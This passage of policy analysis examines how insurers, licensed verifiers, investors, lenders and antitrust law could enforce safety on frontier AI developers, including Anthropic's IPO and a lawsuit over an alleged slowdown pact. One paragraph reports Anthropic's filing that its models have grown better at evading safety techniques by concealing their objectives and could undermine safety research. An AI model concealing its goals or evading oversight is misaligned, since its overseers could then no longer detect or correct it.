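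The limits are low partly because a single model can cause losses at many companies at once. An insurer normally relies on most of its customers having no accident in a given year. If thousands of them use the same model, one defect could produce thousands of claims at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, said the industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide frontier models.

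Developers also limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A business that paid $100,000 in that period and then lost $10 million because of a faulty model could recover at most 1 per cent of its loss. The cap also reduces what the developer's insurer might have to pay, so the insurer has less reason to look for faults that harm customers. These terms do not bind outsiders such as Hugging Face, who never agreed to them.

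### The case for licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which a government would decide which safety outcomes it wanted and license private firms to make sure developers achieved them. Developers would have to buy this oversight but could choose among the licensed firms. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, summarises the case for this and similar proposals before arguing against them. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies that build it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They expect private verifiers to be closer to the technology, and competition to push them to improve their methods.

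For example, a government might require that a model almost never give usable instructions for making a biological weapon. One verifier might ask developers to filter the model's answers, while another might ask them to let only vetted scientists ask certain questions. If both methods met the target, developers would prefer the cheaper one, and the government would not have had to predict which one that was.

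Several American bills use some version of this idea, with private firms called independent verification organisations. Weil described the situation in July 2026.

| Measure | Role of the verifiers | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal FRONTIER Act | The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers, which would audit how they manage risk and report to federal overseers | Introduced in the House |
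| California SB 813 | A private body accredited by the attorney general would set standards, and developers that met them would gain protection from lawsuits | Failed |
| Connecticut AI law | The consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it | Enacted as a pilot |
| Virginia study | A state commission will examine the idea | Under way |

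Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards. Hadfield's model relies on the government to define the outcome. Without a defined outcome, verifiers would mostly have to judge a developer's procedures, which a dishonest company can easily make look sound, as the breast implant maker PIP showed.

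### Weil's objection and the replies

Under these frameworks, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. Weil argues that this repeats the mistake made with credit ratings, because a developer can look for a lenient verifier. If each of Connecticut's five verifiers independently had a 90 per cent chance of rejecting an unsafe model, a developer that could approach all five would have a 41 per cent chance of finding one that would approve it. Weil thinks legal protection makes this worse, because a developer will ignore ways to reduce harm that aren't needed to earn the certificate.

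Supporters of verifiers reply that the government can revoke the licence of any verifier that is too lenient. Weil answers that this requires officials who can second-guess technical judgments and resist powerful companies, and that a government with such officials would have little need for verifiers. This overstates the difficulty, because the government can check verifiers without repeating all their work. In Gujarat, back-checkers repeated only a fifth of the auditors' readings. A government may be able to hire enough experts to repeat one assessment in five, but not enough to carry out every assessment itself.

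Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical products for more than a century. Weil notes that it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the testing, and he thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want a test they can trust. Frontier AI differs because much of its danger falls on people who never chose to use it.

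He would instead require developers to carry liability insurance and let insurers do the verifying. An insurer could hire the same experts a verifier would, and would have to pay if their assessment was wrong. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers had enough money to pay claims, neither of which requires much knowledge of AI.

This gives the insurer a better incentive than a fee alone, but cyber insurance had a serious problem that could recur here. Cyber insurers kept their inspections light for fear of losing customers, and AI developers would also choose their insurers. Weil expects an insurer that underprices a risk to pay for the mistake, but this could take a long time. If the yearly chance of a claim is 1 per cent, the insurer has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one. During that time, a careless insurer looks as good as a careful one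 and may charge less.

Weil accepts that insurance will not work by itself for the most extreme risks, because the insurer could not pay for the losses either. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect. His plan would therefore still need people in government who understand the assessments. He argues that many precautions against insurable losses, such as stronger containment, would also reduce the extreme risks. That argument does not cover the $20 million containment system, because an insurer whose coverage is capped at $1 billion would not ask for it.

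His main objection is also easier to answer than he suggests. It applies when developers choose their own verifiers, which a bill could prevent. The regulator could assign each developer a licensed verifier for several years at a fixed fee, so that the verifier wouldn't lose future business by writing a harsh report. In the Connecticut example, the unsafe model's chance of approval would fall from 41 to 10 per cent.

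A government could also use verifiers and insurers together. CSIS wants verifiers licensed because insurers cannot see how their customers use AI, and an independent assessment would help insurers set premiums. Weil suggests that an insurer could pay an outside firm to evaluate a developer. He notes that linking verification to insurance would take only an amendment to the FRONTIER Act, as would letting the regulator assign the verifiers.

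## Investors and lenders as enforcers of AI safety

Frontier developers need large amounts of money, as well as chips and insurance. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion before it sold any shares to the public. Investors and lenders could make safety a condition of their funding. They would act as intermediaries if they enforced a government's rule, and as regulators if they wrote their own.

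### What investors and lenders can do

An investor's best chance to set terms comes before it pays, when the developer still wants the money and the investor would lose only an opportunity by walking away. Afterwards, the developer spends the money and the investor owns part of the company, so any punishment that lowers the company's value also hurts the investor.

Investors keep some leverage when they pay in instalments. In March 2025 OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank, that would shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. The condition worked, but it was meant to give investors ordinary shares in place of capped profits and had nothing to do with safety.

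Lenders can write covenants, which are promises that the borrower must keep until it repays. Some lenders charge slightly less interest if the borrower meets an environmental target. On a $10 billion loan, a discount of 0.05 percentage points is worth $5 million a year, so a developer facing a $200 million compliance bill would give up the discount rather than comply. The right to demand early repayment is much more powerful, but a lender that uses it may bankrupt the borrower and lose part of the loan.

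Large private investors often get a board seat. A director sees confidential information and can question managers, but has only one vote and owes a duty to the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes Anthropic's board before the public offering. Preferred shareholders, the outside investors with voting rights, chose one of seven directors, common shareholders chose two, and a trust chose four. An earlier charter required either the investors' director or 61 per cent of the board to approve certain decisions, but the list of those decisions was secret.

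Shareholders can also vote, ask for information or sell. In the United States, shareholder proposals are usually advisory, so a board can ignore them even if they pass. A request for information has force mainly when the company expects to need the investor again. Selling existing shares takes no money from the company, because another investor buys them. It hurts the company only if it lowers the share price enough to make new capital more expensive. Berk and van Binsbergen, in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimate that socially minded investors would need to hold over 80 per cent of all investable wealth to raise a shunned company's cost of capital by one percentage point.

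### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic went public in November 2026. The base offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how the company separated ownership from control.

| Share class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
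|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything, including directors the trust does not choose | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

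If every Class A shareholder opposed the founders, the founders would still win by 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic told buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Public votes could decide an issue if the founders failed to agree among themselves, because the founders' voting share would then follow the split in Class A votes. The founders also lose that share once fewer than three of them have remained in the company for 90 days.

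The trust has no financial stake, so it can put safety ahead of profit without losing money. In October, its trustees included a former Federal Reserve chairman, a physicist, and the heads of a health charity and a security think tank. Mowshowitz considers it a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Before the offering, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. That could help safety if shareholders wanted to cut testing to increase profits, but it also means shareholders who wanted more testing could not insist on it.

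Buyers could have rejected these terms, but few seem to have done so, since the shares rose 17 per cent on their first day. Similar terms are becoming common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years.

Anthropic also has little immediate need for any one investor. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the offering. But he puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If revenue fell short, Anthropic might need new investors or lenders, who could then set conditions that the buyers in November could not.

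Public shareholders can also sue to enforce Anthropic's duty, as a public benefit corporation, to balance their financial interests against a public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty might lead some investors to discount the stock. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue if together they own at least $2 million of its stock, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price. They would be unlikely to win unless the directors had conflicts of interest or ignored the issue, because the law protects an informed and disinterested decision that a reasonable person could defend.

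### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. The foundation received about 26 per cent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft, but Microsoft does not choose the board.

Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60 per cent of the votes at Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, although he owns a much smaller part of the company. A shareholder proposal that he opposes therefore gets only about 20 per cent of the vote even if it wins half of the remaining votes.

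Shareholders have nevertheless made demands about AI. At Meta's 2025 annual meeting, one proposal asked for a report on how the company oversaw its use of data for AI. At Microsoft's meeting that December, investors asked for a report on how well the company checked whether customers were using its technology to violate human rights. That proposal failed but won roughly a quarter of the votes. Both proposals dealt with present-day uses of AI and data, whereas a rule for frontier developers would mainly concern the capabilities of new models before their release.

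### What the filing told investors

Investors can enforce a safety rule only if they can tell which developers follow it. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing described risks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in the risk section, more than four times the length of Meta's.

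Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The company also said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Its models also do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

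A market strategist quoted by Ortutay praised this openness as a strength of American capital markets, and it does give investors more information than a private company would have to publish. But a long list of possible disasters does not show whether Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. The law encourages companies to warn about everything, because investors can sue over a danger that a company left out but usually not over one it described. Banks file needless suspicious activity reports for much the same reason.

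Mowshowitz thinks the filing also played down the danger by mentioning extinction only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that public investors would struggle to judge the technology's potential benefits and risks. To compare developers, these investors would need each one to report the same things in the same way, such as results on common dangerous-capability tests and the number of serious incidents. An investor negotiating a private deal can ask for such information but would need experts to interpret it.

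### Growth or a safer portfolio

Investors who own little besides AI shares gain from fast growth and bear only a fraction of the harm from an accident. Some scholars expect large pension and index funds to take a different view because they own a little of almost everything. The legal scholar Madison Condon applied this argument to climate change in *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020). A fund that owns shares in both oil companies and businesses vulnerable to flooding has a reason to want lower emissions, even at some cost to the oil companies.

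Suppose a $100 billion fund has $1 billion in an AI developer and $99 billion in everything else. A safety measure would reduce the developer's value by 2 per cent, costing the fund $20 million. It would also make an AI disaster half a percentage point less likely, and such a disaster would reduce the value of the fund's other holdings by 10 per cent. The measure would therefore save the fund about $50 million on average, so the fund should support it. A founder whose entire $1 billion fortune is in the developer would also lose $20 million, but would save only $5 million on average even if the disaster would make the company worthless.

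But the fund also profits if AI makes the other companies more productive. If the safety measure delayed AI enough to reduce the value of the fund's other holdings by 0.1 per cent, the fund would lose $99 million and should oppose the measure. A diversified owner's interest in a safety measure therefore depends on how much it slows useful AI. Such an owner might gain from a requirement to secure a model against theft and lose from a long pause.

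Fund managers also have weaker incentives to push for safety than the funds they run. A manager that campaigns for safety pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other investor. Clients usually compare a manager with the market, so a disaster that hurts every portfolio need not make it look worse than its competitors. Roberto Tallarita's *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* adds that much climate damage would fall on people and economies that these portfolios barely represent. The same is true of AI accidents that harm people without lowering share prices.

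Lenders have more reason than shareholders to want a developer to be cautious. A shareholder may accept a gamble that could either triple the developer's value or destroy it, but a lender receives the same interest if the gamble succeeds and may lose its money if it fails. This makes lenders wary of accidents that could bankrupt the developer, though less so if they can seize its chips or data centres when it defaults.

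Nobody supervises investors or lenders as enforcers of AI safety. The SEC can punish a fund that lies to clients about how it votes its shares, but it does not check whether the fund asked a developer sensible questions about testing.

### What investor pressure has achieved elsewhere

The strongest evidence on investor pressure comes from a randomised experiment that Heeb and Kölbel (2024) report in *The Impact of Climate Engagement*. They worked with an index provider, a company that compiles the lists of shares that many funds copy. The provider randomly chose 300 of 1,227 international companies and wrote to urge them to commit to a science-based climate target if they wanted to stay in its climate indices. After a year, 21 per cent of those 300 companies had committed, compared with 15.7 per cent of the rest.

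The 300 letters produced about 16 extra commitments, a good result for an action that cost very little. The request was also specific, and the company could verify that it had complied. But the experiment measured only commitments to set targets, which are easier to make than cuts in emissions.

Longer campaigns can achieve more. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) examines 2,152 attempts by a large asset manager to change environmental, social or governance practices at 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. The manager succeeded in 18 per cent of these attempts. Shares in companies where it succeeded outperformed similar shares by about 7 per cent over the following year, with no such effect where it failed. The manager chose its targets, so it may have picked companies that were ready to improve. Environmental and social campaigns succeeded more often when investors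 worked together.

Companies in these studies could usually expect investors to have influence over them later through votes, index membership or new capital. But investors who sent a letter to Anthropic or Meta could not outvote the founders.

### The collapse of the net-zero alliances

Insurers and banks tried joint pressure on a much larger scale. Members of the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, founded in 2021, promised that emissions linked to the policies they sold would reach net zero by 2050. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance made a similar promise about their lending and investments.

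The insurers' alliance had about 30 members when Munich Re left in March 2023, citing antitrust risk. Twenty-three Republican state attorneys general wrote to the members in May, warning that their targets might break antitrust law. More than half the members left within months. The alliance dropped its requirement that members set targets, and in 2024 the United Nations replaced it with a discussion forum.

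The bank alliance grew from 43 members to more than 140. Goldman Sachs left in December 2024, and the other five largest American banks followed within about five weeks, just before Donald Trump returned to office. Canadian and Japanese banks left in the following months. The remaining members loosened their climate goal in April 2025, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer, and the alliance closed in October.

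Its members' climate commitments also changed their lending very little. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used lending records from 19 European countries to compare banks that made climate commitments with banks that did not. Both groups reduced lending to polluting sectors, but the committed banks did not reduce it noticeably more, and the researchers could rule out an extra cut larger than 2.6 per cent. Borrowers were also no more likely to set climate targets after their bank had done so. Members therefore ran a legal and political risk for promises that had little effect, which helps explain why so many left when the risk grew.

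### When joint refusal breaks competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, but they usually weigh the benefits and harms of other agreements.

A joint refusal is legally riskiest when the participants compete with one another and together control something the target cannot do without. It also has the most leverage then, so banks that all agreed to turn away developers that skip safety tests might have to justify the agreement in court.

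A good safety reason may not be enough to justify restricting competition under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering association's rule that banned its members from bidding competitively. The association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful, and only Congress could make an exception on that ground.

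Each investor can still set its own conditions, and lenders that jointly fund one loan can normally agree on its terms. Investors and lenders can also jointly ask Congress for a law, and they can help develop common safety tests as long as each decides for itself how to use the results. Even an investor that acts alone can be sued. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, alleging that it forced OpenAI to use only Microsoft's cloud. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a judge dismissed the users' antitrust claim but refused to send the remaining claims to arbitration.

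Diversified funds could face antitrust claims if they press AI companies on safety, because they own shares in competing companies. In 2024 Texas and other Republican-led states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, alleging that they had used their stakes in rival coal producers to reduce output. The fund managers denied it, but in August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead. A fund that wanted a safer AI industry would also need to press several rivals at once, and asking them all to slow down would resemble what the states alleged.

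### The subscribers' suit against AI developers

The developers themselves now face such a claim. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for industry-wide limits on the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California.

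Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, explains the harm the plaintiffs allege. Subscribers pay for a product that keeps improving, so if the companies agree to improve it more slowly, subscribers get less for the same price. If the agreement reduced the value of a $20 monthly subscription by 5 per cent, each subscriber would lose $12 a year. Because antitrust law triples damages, ten million subscribers could claim $360 million for each year. The plaintiffs concede that the effect on products has not yet appeared.

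The plaintiffs built the case from public statements and press reports, without internal documents or confidential witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes how they use the companies' caution against them. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, which the plaintiffs treat as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, which the plaintiffs treat as proof of intent.

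Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. Doing so could be commercially difficult. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies committed themselves to something, because public statements in favour of the same idea do not necessarily amount to an agreement. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be OpenAI's confirmation that it had already worked with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. If the companies only compared safety methods, their work together would be much easier to defend than an agreement to limit progress.

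The case is at an early stage. When Levine updated his account on 3 October, none of the companies had responded and the court had not certified a class, which the plaintiffs need before they can represent other subscribers. Responses were due in mid-October, and the court had scheduled the first case conference for 23 December 2026.

Congress could remove the uncertainty with an antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported one attempt, and *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to protect joint work on AI security risks. The Trump administration is sceptical. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that AI companies were sincere in asking for regulation and an exemption at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.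 Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies had sought a broad exemption, which the administration saw as an attempt to keep out competitors.

A broad antitrust exemption would be hard to justify, since companies could use it to delay one another's products for profit. The lawyer Evan Miller argues that companies already have several legal ways to cooperate on safety (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The agencies could provide it in their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they last issued in 2000 and are now rewriting (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026).

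### What state backing could add

A legal duty would avoid much of the antitrust problem. If a law barred investors and lenders from funding unlicensed training runs, each would refuse because the law required it, without any agreement among them. Developers could find a financier that imposed no conditions only outside the law's reach. Like cloud companies, investors would only have to check the licence.

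Governments could help investors and lenders see safety problems by requiring every large developer to publish the same kinds of test results and incident reports, and by having an independent party check them. Ordinary securities disclosure is less suitable because it covers what matters to a company's financial value, so it may leave out serious dangers that fall mostly on people outside the company.

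A stock exchange could make independent safety testing a condition of listing. But American exchanges need the SEC's approval for their rules, and in December 2024 a federal appeals court struck down Nasdaq's rule on disclosing board diversity because it was too remote from the purposes of securities law. A safety rule would face a similar challenge unless Congress authorised it or the exchange could show that it protected investors. The rule would also apply only once a company sought to list, and Anthropic built its frontier models and raised $141 billion before it listed.

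States can also intervene when a developer changes its structure. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California before it could complete its 2025 restructuring. Under the terms agreed with Delaware, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security matters. A committee of the non-profit can also stop the release of a model. Although $20 billion from SoftBank depended on the same restructuring, the public officials obtained the safety conditions.
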